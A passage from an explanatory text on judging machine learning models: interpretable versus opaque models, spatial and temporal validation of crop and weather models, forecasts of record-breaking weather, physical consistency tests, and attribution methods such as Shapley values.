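Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that what limits how much people can learn from a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She compares three neural networks. One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin, and because doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, its outputs can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, Deep Patient, predicts 78 diseases from medical records, but partly by tracking earlier doctors' decisions to order tests. The third predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photos. Given photos of one gay man and one straight man, it labelled them correctly 91 percent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones in the womb, although the network was also using grooming and the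 way people pose. All three networks are equally opaque, so opacity cannot explain why people can learn more from some than from others.

Link uncertainty also affects readable models, such as the additive but causally unexplained polygenic score.

Sullivan's critics reply that three equally opaque examples can show that something besides opacity matters, but not that opacity is harmless. Sullivan compares a network to a subroutine whose code nobody needs to see, but a programmer knows what the subroutine is supposed to compute, and no one can write down the function that a melanoma network computes. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, has a different objection. A trained model is already tied to the world by its data, but researchers don't know the causal mechanism behind the correlations it has found. This objection is probably more useful to a safety assessor because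 it identifies what could go wrong. A correlation may disappear when the mechanism behind it changes, as the asthma correlation would if hospitals stopped using intensive care.

### Comparisons on tables and images

Rudin's claim about accuracy dates from 2018, and opaque models for tabular data have improved since. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 tasks and found that neural networks now match or beat boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and had long been the best choice.

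Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loans. The winner, TabPFN-3, is a network trained on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. It takes a lender's past loans and new applications as input and makes predictions without further training. The main score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so guessing would score 0.5. With 750 past loans, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700 and logistic regression, a readable model and the industry's usual reference, scored 0.673. In an experiment where 15 percent of borrowers defaulted, the gap was wider, with scores of 0.783 and 0.716.

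Besides ranking borrowers, a credit model has to estimate how many will default. TabPFN-3 underestimated the overall default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by 0.08 points. Baesens and colleagues note that this matters little for deciding whom to approve but is a serious concern in managing a bank's risk. A separate correction step can reduce the error.

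Logistic regression is also a fairly weak baseline for readable models. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on seven datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against misses. The better of logistic regression and a single decision tree came within 0.05 of the best opaque model on five datasets and trailed it by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. XNNTab, a neural network designed to be readable, cut the 0.19 gap to less than 0.01. Choosing a readable model therefore does reduce accuracy on some datasets, but the size of the loss depends heavily on which readable model the developer tries.

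Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods with each other on 216 datasets. Programs that search for a formula and additive models built from many small trees were best at predicting quantities. The ranking was not stable for sorting cases into classes, so a developer who tries one readable method and gives up has learned very little about whether another would work.

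The assumption behind the Rashomon argument does not hold for images, because no simple function of the pixels comes close to a good detector. A camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, none of which means anything alone, and a rule about particular pixels fails when a pedestrian moves slightly. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains on images, and Baesens and colleagues call it the uncontested state of the art there. With satellite data, a small decision tree may suit a table of one field's greenness by date, but finding field boundaries or flooded houses in the raw image takes a neural network.

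### Hybrids

Some designs make only part of the model readable. Rudin describes networks that identify birds by comparing parts of a new photo with stored examples, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. They were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. The comparisons determine the answer, but an opaque network still calculates how similar two heads are.

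A concept bottleneck puts named quantities in the middle of the model. In a driverless taxi, a network might turn the camera image into scores for "person present", "at the kerb" and "facing the road", and a short rule might use those scores to decide whether to slow down. An engineer can correct a wrong score and see whether the decision changes. But somebody has to label every concept in the training images, and the rule cannot use anything missing from the list. If the developer trains the network and the rule together, the scores may also carry information that their names do not suggest. The network itself is still opaque, so the engineer cannot read why it scored "person present" at 0.1.

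In weather models, a developer can keep the equations for air and heat and train a network only for a process they handle badly, such as clouds. The program can then use known physical laws to limit the result, for example by removing any water the network creates from nothing. But the equations carry the network's errors from one step to the next. A bias of 0.01 degrees per six-hour step could grow to 0.4 degrees over a ten-day forecast, so the team has to test the combined model as well as the cloud network.

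An opaque network can help build a readable model for tabular data. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which uses a pre-trained network to estimate the curves of an additive model in one pass. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that a network with a readable effect for each input performs about as well as its opaque counterpart.

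### Making the choice

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or small tree, moving to an additive model, and measuring what each increase in complexity gains. The developer should make these comparisons on cases from the conditions of use and keep the results. Rudin proposes a law requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones were. Rudin's stricter alternative would forbid the opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable one does as well. The reporting rule would be much easier to enforce, because regulators would not have to decide when two models are equally good.

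The size of the gap then has to be weighed against other facts.

| Fact | Favours a readable model | Favours an opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Columns that each mean something | Pixels, sound or laser returns |
| Accuracy gap | No larger than the variation between test samples | Large enough to prevent serious harm |
| Outcomes | Arrive after years, or never | Arrive soon enough to expose errors |
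| Outside knowledge | The user often knows facts the model lacks | Nobody has time to add any |
| Person affected | Needs to contest the decision or act on the reasons | Mainly needs the right answer |

The table leaves out high stakes because they count on both sides. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that greater risk calls for both stronger outside validation and more transparency. Being readable does not in itself make a model safe. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel consider explainable systems unsuitable for high-stakes use until they are fully validated, and would limit them to supervised trials until then. The developer should also check that the people concerned can understand the model. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a study of public-policy decisions in which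 readable models had no inherent advantage in explainability.

The ability to contest a decision can matter more than a difference in accuracy. Suppose a subsidy office checks 1,000 farmers' claims, and a readable model gets 50 wrong while an opaque one gets 46 wrong (these figures are also invented). Farmers can see the readable model's rule and get half of its errors corrected, which leaves 25. With the opaque model they see only the verdict, so they get just a tenth of its errors corrected, which leaves about 41. A pedestrian cannot appeal against a missed detection, so the developer of the taxi's camera should choose the more accurate network and put the effort into testing it.

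## Testing crop, environmental and weather models beyond their training data

A model's test score depends heavily on how the tester chooses the test cases. Developers usually set aside a random tenth or fifth of their examples, train the model on the rest and count its errors on those set aside. For maps and forecasts, this often makes the model look much more accurate than it will be in use, because neighbouring places resemble each other, and so do fields in the same season. To find out how a model performs where it has no close examples, a tester has to set aside whole regions, whole years or the most extreme events.

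### Why random tests overstate a map's accuracy

In an invented example, a forestry agency has measured biomass, the weight of living trees, on 40 plots, ten in each of four districts hundreds of kilometres apart. The districts average 200, 260, 320 and 380 tonnes per hectare. In each district, five plots are 10 tonnes per hectare above the average and five are 10 below. The agency trains a model on rainfall and satellite colour, which differ between districts but have nothing to do with biomass.

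The model can still use them to tell which district a plot is in. If the agency sets aside one plot at a time, the model predicts the average of the other nine plots in that district and is wrong by about 11 tonnes. Map-makers usually summarise such errors as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{predicted})^2}{\sum (\text{actual} - \text{average})^2}$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than predicting the overall average everywhere. Here it is 0.97. Now the agency sets aside a whole district at a time, and the model, with no examples from that district, predicts the average of the other three. The typical error rises to 90 tonnes and *R*² drops to −0.76, so the agency would do better to ignore the model.

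In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) found much the same in real forests. They combined more than 190,000 inventory plots from five central African countries, containing 11.8 million trees, into about 60,000 squares one kilometre across. They then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on nine satellite measurements and 27 environmental variables.

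| Test | *R*² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of the squares set aside | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Whole clusters of squares set aside | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No model, only the average | about 0 | 82 |

The researchers also removed every training square within a chosen distance of the test square. *R*² fell from 0.50 with no gap to about 0.15 with a gap of 50 kilometres, and was practically zero beyond 100 kilometres. Biomass in these forests stays similar over distances of up to about 120 kilometres, so the model had scored well largely because test squares resembled nearby training squares. A second model that used only map coordinates did just as well as the one with 36 satellite and environmental inputs. Those 36 inputs alone could locate a square to within about 25 kilometres.

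Analysts often look for geographical patterns in a model's remaining errors, but this check would have missed the problem because there were no such patterns after the random test.

Some researchers still test their models on randomly chosen data. *Unlocking Roadside Carbon Sequestration Potential* (2026) estimates biomass in strips of vegetation along highways and acknowledges that its random split may make the accuracy look too good, since neighbouring plots share the same conditions. *Crowdsourced biodiversity monitoring fills gaps in global plant trait mapping* (2026) instead tests on spatially separated data. It also maps how much models trained on different parts of the data disagree at each point, which gives users a rough warning of where predictions may be unreliable. Inflated scores can do damage beyond the original study because, as Meyer and Pebesma (2022) point out in *Machine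 learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, researchers often release global maps as open data, and others use them as inputs to further maps.

### Which test answers which question

Setting aside whole regions for testing can also make a map look worse than it is. Suppose 90 percent of the forest on the agency's map lies within 10 kilometres of a measured plot. A test on districts hundreds of kilometres from any training plot then measures errors that the map's users will rarely encounter. The central African model was of some use close to its plots, which may be enough for someone who only needs to fill small gaps between them.

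The agency can avoid both problems by drawing new test sites at random from the whole mapped area and sending people to measure them. Every square then has the same chance of selection, so the average error at those sites is a fair estimate of the average error over the map, however similar neighbouring squares are. Testing on a random tenth of the existing plots does not give a fair estimate, because those plots cluster where foresters were already working. But field trips across a rainforest are expensive, and a map with a low average error can still be useless in some regions.

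| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| How accurate is the map on average? | Measure new sites drawn at random from the whole area |
| How accurate is it 50 km from the nearest plot? | Remove all training plots within 50 km of each test plot |
| Would the model work in a district with no plots? | Set aside one whole district at a time |
| Will it work next season? | Train on past seasons and test on the one after |

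### Leaving out whole years

All the soybean fields in a region go through the same drought. If a random split leaves some of that year's fields in the training data, the model can learn from them that the year was bad. A forecaster in mid-season has no yields from that year to learn from, since nobody has harvested yet.

Mello, Kumar and Nascimento (2026), in *An Input-Frugal Deep Learning Framework for Weather-Driven National Crop-Yield Forecasting*, therefore left out one whole season at a time. They predicted Brazilian soybean yields for 20 seasons from the weather, the crop year and a label for local growing conditions. They paired each municipality's recorded yield with the weather at several points inside it, which created near-copies in the data, so they kept all the points from one municipality and season together in either training or the test. Their best network had a typical error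 of 149 kilograms per hectare in the national yield, or 5.3 percent, compared with about 284 kilograms per hectare for a "farmer" forecast that used a five-year average.

This test is still easier than forecasting. To predict 2010, the network trains on both 2009 and 2011, so it can place 2010 on the rising trend in yields, while a forecaster has only data from earlier years. The five-year average, by contrast, lags behind the trend. If yields rise by 40 kilograms a year, the average of the previous five seasons is 120 kilograms too low, even before any effect of the weather. A stricter test would train the network on the seasons up to a given year, predict the next one and compare the result with a simple trend line. Errors in different municipalities can also cancel out in the national figure, so it is a poor guide to a single farm.

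The labels in a test matter as much as how the data are split. Nejadshamsi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FARM*, estimated canola yields on the Canadian Prairies in 30-metre squares from satellite images, and reported an *R*² of 0.81 on seasons left out of training. But the yields they tested against were county averages, smoothed to give each square a value. The score therefore measures how well the model reproduces differences between counties, not whether it can find the low-yielding parts of a field. To study differences within fields, they used measurements from yield monitors. Further training on a small number of these measurements worked better than training the same network from scratch.

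The satellite images cover every season from 2018 to 2023 except 2021, when a severe drought hit the Prairies, so the test leaves out the year that would probably have been hardest to predict. The test seasons also come from the same part of Canada as the training seasons, so a good score doesn't show whether the model would work for canola in Australia.

### The area of applicability

A user with no test data for a new place can at least check how much its inputs resemble the training data. The "area of applicability" method does this with a dissimilarity index:

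$$DI = \frac{\text{distance from the new place to the nearest training example}}{\text{average distance between training examples}}$$

The distance here is between input values such as rainfall and greenness, not between points on the ground. The analyst first puts the inputs on a common scale and gives more weight to those the model relies on most. To set a limit, the analyst calculates the index for each training example against the examples in the other parts of a cross-validation (a test in which each part of the data is set aside in turn), discards outliers and takes the highest remaining value. A place whose index is above the limit is outside the area of applicability, and the error measured in the test does not apply there.

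The four-field crop model from the first section shows how this works. Its training examples are two wheat fields, with greenness in May and August of (0.8, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.2), and two maize fields, at (0.3, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.7). The average distance between them is 0.52. Each field is 0.14 from its nearest neighbour, so if the analyst sets aside one field at a time, the limit is 0.14/0.52 = 0.27. A pasture at (0.55, 0.55) is 0.35 from the nearest field, which gives it an index of 0.68. This is above the limit, so the method correctly flags the pasture as unlike the training examples.

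A barley field at (0.75, 0.25) is only 0.07 from the nearest wheat field, so its index is 0.14, well within the limit. The model still mistakes it for wheat, as it did in the first section. The method detects unfamiliar inputs, but not familiar ones that mean something different in a new place. It also depends on how the test examples were chosen. If the analyst set them aside at random, the limit and the error estimate apply only to places very like the training plots.

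### Record-breaking weather

Learned weather models train on about forty years of past weather. When a heatwave is hotter than any in those years, the model has no local example to draw on, whereas the equations in a physics-based model still apply.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes the first global test of learned weather models on record-breaking weather, published by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues in 2026. Zhang's team took the hottest, coldest and windiest conditions at each place between 1979 and 2017 from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. For later weather that broke those records, they compared forecasts from three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with those from HRES, ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast. The learned models did well on ordinary weather, but they forecast too few records and underestimated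 how extreme the records were. Their errors grew as the weather went further beyond the old record. Zhang's team concluded that learned models have a structural difficulty in extrapolating.

The three learned models are deterministic, so each gives one forecast. Newer ones are probabilistic and give an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. If 10 of 50 forecasts break a record, the chance of a record is 20 percent. ECMWF's physics-based system also produces an ensemble, by running its equations 50 times with slightly different starting conditions.

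In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (October 2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They tested two learned models from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast that they call WeatherGen. The last row of the table uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if a record was set, 0 if not).

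| | Physics-based ensemble | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–17% | 11–21% |
| Records that occurred for each one forecast | 1.48 | 0.97 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | – | 24% | 21% |

Weather services normally correct raw ensembles statistically before using them. When Wessel and colleagues corrected the physics-based ensemble this way, it missed about as few records as the learned ensembles, but its Brier score improved by only 14 percent.

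Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, on weather from 2022. They scored the probability each ensemble gave to a record being broken and how far beyond the record its forecasts went. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based ensemble, by 18 to 34 percent on record heat and 34 to 41 percent on record cold. Ten days ahead, their lead was only 2 to 10 percent on heat and 9 to 17 percent on cold. Three of the four also did better on record wind at two days, by 16 to 19 percent, but the small GenCast did 29 percent worse.

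### Why the studies disagree

Suppose a weather pattern brings 42°C one time in five and 37°C otherwise, and the local record is 40°C. A deterministic model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 38°C, because no other single number has a smaller squared error over all the days. On record-breaking days, that forecast is 4 degrees too low. A forecaster who always says 42°C is exactly right on those days but 5 degrees too high on the other four days in five.

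Zhang's team scored only the cases in which a record fell, so false alarms did not count. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma, because it gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Van Velthoven and colleagues, like Wessel and colleagues, used a score that includes every day but looks only at temperatures above the record *r*:

$$\int_r^\infty \left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\right]^2 dz$$

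Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *z*, and the second term is 1 if the actual temperature *x* was at most *z* and 0 if not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Error when the record falls | Average score over all days |
|---|---|---|
| 38°C | 4°C | 0.40 |
| 42°C | 0°C | 1.60 |
| 20% chance of 42°C, otherwise 37°C | 4°C (using the average) | 0.32 |

The exaggerated forecast scores best if only record-breaking days are counted, even though it scores worst across all days. An unexaggerated probability scores best across all days, and only a probabilistic model can provide one.

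In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), Biegert, Zhang (who led the original study) and colleagues use real forecasts to show that the scoring method can change which model does better. They compared HRES with deterministic versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora on the same 708 forecast start times in 2022. HRES tended to do better when they scored only the extremes that occurred, while the learned models generally did better when they used weighted scores that cover every day. The learned models' errors were mostly missed records, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms.

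The weighted scores also penalise some errors more than others. One gives a 1-point penalty for forecasting 39°C when the temperature reaches 41°C, which misses a 40°C record, but a 3-point penalty for forecasting 41°C when it reaches only 39°C. This suits a grid operator for whom false alarms are expensive, but it would be a strange choice for a health service trying to prevent deaths from heat.

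Another approach is to measure how informative a single forecast is after its systematic errors are corrected. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used the same statistical method to convert each deterministic forecast for 2020 into probabilities. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extreme events in most settings, including record-breaking events. This result shows what the models could achieve at best, because the researchers fitted the correction to the same year they tested it on, while a forecaster would have to fit it on earlier years.

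Another way to get probabilities from a deterministic model is to run it many times with small changes to the starting data. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, did this with three models and four kinds of change. This brought the results closer to those of purpose-built ensembles, but did not match them. The choice of model mattered more than the kind of change, and all three models predicted extreme temperatures better than extreme rain.

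The ranking of the models can change with the data used to check their forecasts. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 (counting each grid square and time separately). ERA5 contains 622,799, and the two have only 317,268 in common. Against ERA5, the learned models lost much of their lead, and at some forecast times they fell behind the physics-based ensemble. They were ahead again, by 7 to 19 percent, when checked against temperature readings from 5,778 weather stations. The station result is the most persuasive of the three because neither learned model trained directly on station readings, although both ECMWF's estimate and ERA5 make use of them.

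The newer studies weaken the claim that learned models cannot forecast beyond past records, at least for heat, but they do not show that the models forecast the worst events well. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' test, about 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat records two days ahead came from days when no record fell, because it gave fewer false alarms. For heat far beyond the old record, its forecasts were 18 percent worse than those of the physics-based ensemble, though that comparison rests on 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave. When they repeated Zhang's kind of comparison with deterministic models, the ranking on temperature depended on which data they treated as true, but HRES was consistently better at forecasting the strength of record winds. That finding is still subject to the forecaster's dilemma, so it may partly reflect HRES's greater readiness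 to forecast strong winds.

### Events with no precedent nearby

Weather that sets a local record may be ordinary elsewhere in a model's training data. Parts of England first reached 40°C in 2022, for example, but a global model has plenty of examples of that temperature from Spain. To test whether a model can forecast events more extreme than any it was trained on, researchers can remove the most extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and check its forecasts of those events.

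A team that included Sun and Hassanzadeh studied this question with tropical cyclones, and later with the unprecedented rain that fell on Dubai in 2024. Drawing on this work, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists unprecedented extremes among the known failures of learned weather models, but also reports that the models can "translocate", meaning they learn from similar events in other regions. A desert city may therefore get a useful forecast of a storm it has never had if similar storms have struck elsewhere. There is much less reason for confidence when a storm is stronger than any in the training data worldwide. Wessel and colleagues likewise consider it an open question whether learned models can forecast cyclones and extreme rain beyond the historical record.

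### Tests of physical behaviour

Forecast scores compare a model's predictions with the weather that followed. Researchers can also test whether the model's atmosphere behaves like the real one, which may reveal faults that have not yet affected the scores.

One test is whether models reproduce the butterfly effect in its strict sense. In the real atmosphere, a small disturbance in a thunderstorm can grow and spread until it changes the weather over a continent. The smaller the initial error, the faster it grows at first, so better measurements bring less and less improvement. Hassanzadeh and colleagues made tiny changes to the starting data of several models. The differences between forecasts grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physics-based models, but grew slowly in the learned ones, at the same rate however small the change was.

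Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. A network they trained on ERA5 gave useful predictions 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Predicting backwards should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase information about the past. When they ran the equations of a simplified system backwards, the values grew uncontrollably almost at once.

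They trace both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast processes. In the simplified system, which had 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks trained on every variable at every time step reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time, showed a similar pattern. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect, while the 1-hour network's errors grew more realistically but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The Pangu-Weather result is weaker evidence because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour one, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up.

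*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) provides tests for three other kinds of behaviour and applies them to ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020.

Conservation tests check whether the model creates or destroys air, water or energy. The total mass of dry air should not change, so the tester fits a straight line to it over time and reports the slope as a percentage of the starting mass. Water and energy totals change, through rain and sunshine for example, so for these the tester subtracts the trend in ERA5.

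Tests of energy across scales check whether the model keeps fine detail in the wind. At each wavelength, the tester divides the wind energy in the forecast by the energy in ERA5. The "effective resolution" is the wavelength at which this ratio drops below one half and stays there. Deterministic models tend to lose detail because a blurred storm gives a smaller error than a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place, which counts as two errors, one where the storm should have been and one where it was forecast.

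Balance tests check whether different outputs are consistent with each other. Away from the equator, large-scale wind blows roughly along lines of equal pressure, and faster where the lines are close together. The tester calculates this "geostrophic" wind from the pressure pattern and measures how much the forecast wind differs from it. Real wind differs from it too, so the tester subtracts the difference found in ERA5. A similar test compares the temperature of a layer of air with its thickness, since warm air takes up more room.

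| Model, over ten days or at day ten | Water drift (% per day) | Energy drift (% per day) | Effective resolution (km) | Excess wind imbalance (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | −0.101 | −0.0101 | 112 | 0.17 |
| NeuralGCM (hybrid) | +0.018 | +0.0029 | 315 | −0.50 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.270 | −0.0175 | 505 | 1.76 |
| GraphCast | +0.185 | −0.0023 | 1,127 | 2.08 |
| FuXi | not available | not available | 3,128 | 28.79 |

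NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physical equations and a trained network, does well throughout, and its 315-kilometre limit comes from its grid. FuXi's winds have almost no relation to its pressure pattern by day ten. GraphCast blurs features narrower than about 1,100 kilometres, which include most weather fronts. The physics-based model HRES does not pass every test either, since it loses energy about four times as fast as GraphCast. In the layer-thickness test, the learned models departed less from perfect balance than ERA5 does, but Kasteleyn and colleagues take this as another sign of smoothing.

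Probabilistic models blur less. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of them, including the ensemble version of ECMWF's AIFS. The three without built-in equations had realistic amounts of wind energy at each scale, but the energy did not move from small scales to large ones as it should. In AIFS and GenCast, energy built up at small scales, perhaps because both use random noise that is unrelated from one point to the next. They used forecasts from a single day in June 2021, so other weather might give different results.

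### Does it matter if the forecasts are accurate?

People who answer no can point to physics-based models, which also leave out real physics when it helps. Many omit sound waves, which slow down the calculation and hardly affect the weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that learned models benefit similarly from omitting small, fast processes, since they learn the average effect of those processes without the errors of simulating them. On this view, the missing butterfly effect helps to explain why the forecasts are good, and an agency that required it would get worse forecasts. The AIFS upgrade described in the first section fits this view, because correcting the model's circulation did not directly improve its scores.

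The counterargument is that scores cover only the weather of the test period and the quantities chosen for scoring. A model may get the temperature right through a shortcut that stops working in a warmer climate or a stronger storm. Unrealistic error growth could also make an ensemble overconfident, especially several weeks ahead, when the forecast depends on how quickly small differences grow. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also accept this, and regard the missing physics as an advantage for forecasting large-scale weather over the coming days but a defect in long climate simulations.

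How much a failed test matters probably depends on how the output is used. A shop that orders ice cream from a three-day temperature forecast can ignore whether the model reproduces the butterfly effect, because it finds out within days whether the forecasts are accurate. A hydrologist who feeds rain, temperature and wind into a flood model needs them to be consistent with each other, which good scores for each variable separately do not guarantee. Someone planning a dam for the climate of 2080 cannot check the forecast, so physical tests are among the few kinds of evidence available.

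### A checklist for an agency

A forecaster or agency that is considering a learned model can work through these questions before relying on it.

1. What decision will the output support? Write down the quantity, place, lead time and size of event that matter. A good score for average temperature over the globe is weak evidence about heavy rain in one valley.
2. How far are the places of use from the training data? For a map, ask for accuracy at that distance, and for an area of applicability based on the same test. Then ask a local expert what the inputs might fail to distinguish, such as barley from wheat.
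3. Did the test follow the order of time? Ask for results from a model that trained only on earlier years, and compare them with a trend line or another cheap forecast.
4. Where did the true values come from? Prefer thermometers, rain gauges and weighed harvests to reconstructions and interpolated averages. If only reconstructions exist, repeat the test with a second one.
5. Does the score include false alarms as well as misses, and does it weigh them as the agency would?
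6. How many separate extreme events did the test contain? A single heatwave can break records in hundreds of grid squares, so count heatwaves.
7. Can users take the probabilities at face value? Suppose lowering a reservoir costs €1 million and prevents €20 million of flood damage. The operator should then act when the chance of a flood is above 5 percent. If the ensemble forecasts floods only two-thirds as often as they happen, a true chance of 7 percent will appear as less than 5, and the operator will do nothing.
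8. Which physical tests bear on this use? Check the water budget before using the output in a flood model, and the match between wind and pressure before using it for storm surges.
9. What happens when the starting data or the model changes? Repeat the tests after every upgrade, including upgrades to the physics-based system that supplies the starting data.
10. What will the agency do when the model is wrong? Keep a physics-based forecast for comparison, and decide in advance who will look into large disagreements and which forecast to follow until they have.

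## Ranking the inputs behind a prediction

When a crop model mislabels a field, or a learned weather forecast differs sharply from a physics-based one, the people who rely on the model want to know which inputs led to the output. An attribution scores each input by how much it contributed. The scores form a ranking for a table of measurements and a heatmap for an image. Engineers use such heatmaps to study driving networks. Researchers can calculate attributions for almost any model, and they often treat a sensible-looking ranking as evidence that a model has learned the right things, but whether it is good evidence depends on what the scores measure.

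### Three ways to score two inputs

Suppose a model predicts a meadow's hay yield, in tonnes per hectare, from rain (*r*, in hundreds of millimetres) and nitrogen fertiliser (*n*, in hundreds of kilograms per hectare). The numbers are invented.

$$\text{yield} = 2 + 3r + n + 2rn$$

The last term is there because fertiliser helps more when the grass has water. For a meadow with 200 millimetres of rain and 100 kilograms of fertiliser, the model predicts 13 tonnes. It predicts 8 tonnes with rain alone, 3 with fertiliser alone and 2 with neither. An attribution has to divide the 11-tonne increase from 2 to 13 between rain and fertiliser.

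**Occlusion** removes one input at a time and records how much the prediction falls. Without rain it falls from 13 tonnes to 3, so rain scores 10. Without fertiliser it falls from 13 to 8, so fertiliser scores 5. The scores add up to 15, although removing both inputs lowers the prediction by only 11, because occlusion counts twice the 4 tonnes that rain and fertiliser produce only in combination.

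**Gradient methods** start from the model's slope, which is how fast the prediction changes when one input changes slightly. Here the slope is 3 + 2*n* = 5 for rain and 1 + 2*r* = 5 for fertiliser. A little more of either would therefore raise the yield at the same rate, but this doesn't mean that both contributed equally. Multiplying each slope by the amount of the input gives 10 and 5, the same as occlusion in this case. Slopes can mislead when a model levels off. If the model capped yields at 12 tonnes, both slopes would be zero for this meadow, although rain and fertiliser account for most of its hay.

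"Integrated gradients" avoids this problem by averaging the slope along a straight line from no rain and no fertiliser to the actual amounts. In the uncapped model, the slope for rain rises from 3 to 5 and averages 4, so two units of rain score 8. The slope for fertiliser rises from 1 to 5 and averages 3, so one unit scores 3. The scores add up to 11.

**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The analyst adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each input adds to the prediction. Rain adds 6 tonnes if it comes first (from 2 to 8) and 10 if it comes second (from 3 to 13), so it scores 8. Fertiliser adds 1 or 5, so it scores 3. For any number of inputs, the score of input *i* is

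$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of them that does not include *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* have their actual values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, it is always one half.

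| Method | Rain | Fertiliser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Slope | 5 | 5 | – |
| Slope × input | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Shapley values | 8 | 3 | 11 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here, but they differ for some models. Exact Shapley values also take far more computation. Ten inputs form 1,024 groups and thirty form more than a billion, so analysts usually estimate the values with a family of methods called SHAP.

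### Choosing the baseline

All these scores except the plain slope compare the meadow with a baseline, here a meadow that had no rain and no fertiliser. Changing the baseline changes the scores. If the farmer asks why this meadow did better than a neighbour's, which had the same fertiliser but only 100 millimetres of rain, the baseline prediction is 8 tonnes. Rain then scores 5, and fertiliser scores zero because both meadows had the same amount of it.

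Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show how much the choice of baseline matters. Their network uses a map of one year's temperatures to estimate the average global temperature, leaving out natural year-to-year swings such as El Niño. It gave 15.4°C for a simulated 2022. Scores measured against a map of zeros, for which the network gave about 0°C, explain why the Earth is not frozen. The high scores were mostly in the tropics and subtropics, where the planet stores much of its heat. Scores measured against the average map for 1850–1880, for which the network gave 14.1°C, explain why 2022 was warmer than that period. The high scores were then in regions such as the Himalayas, eastern Asia and the Southern Ocean.

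Some methods don't let the analyst choose the baseline. Multiplying a slope by its input implicitly sets the baseline to zero, so an input of zero gets a score of zero even if that value matters to the prediction. Methods with different baselines measure different things, so an analyst who compares them may mistake a difference in scores for a disagreement.

### Two inputs that are exact copies

Now suppose a weather station has two thermometers whose readings, *x*₁ and *x*₂, always match. Three models could learn from the same data:

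$$A = 10x_1, \qquad B = 5x_1 + 5x_2, \qquad C = 20x_1 - 10x_2$$

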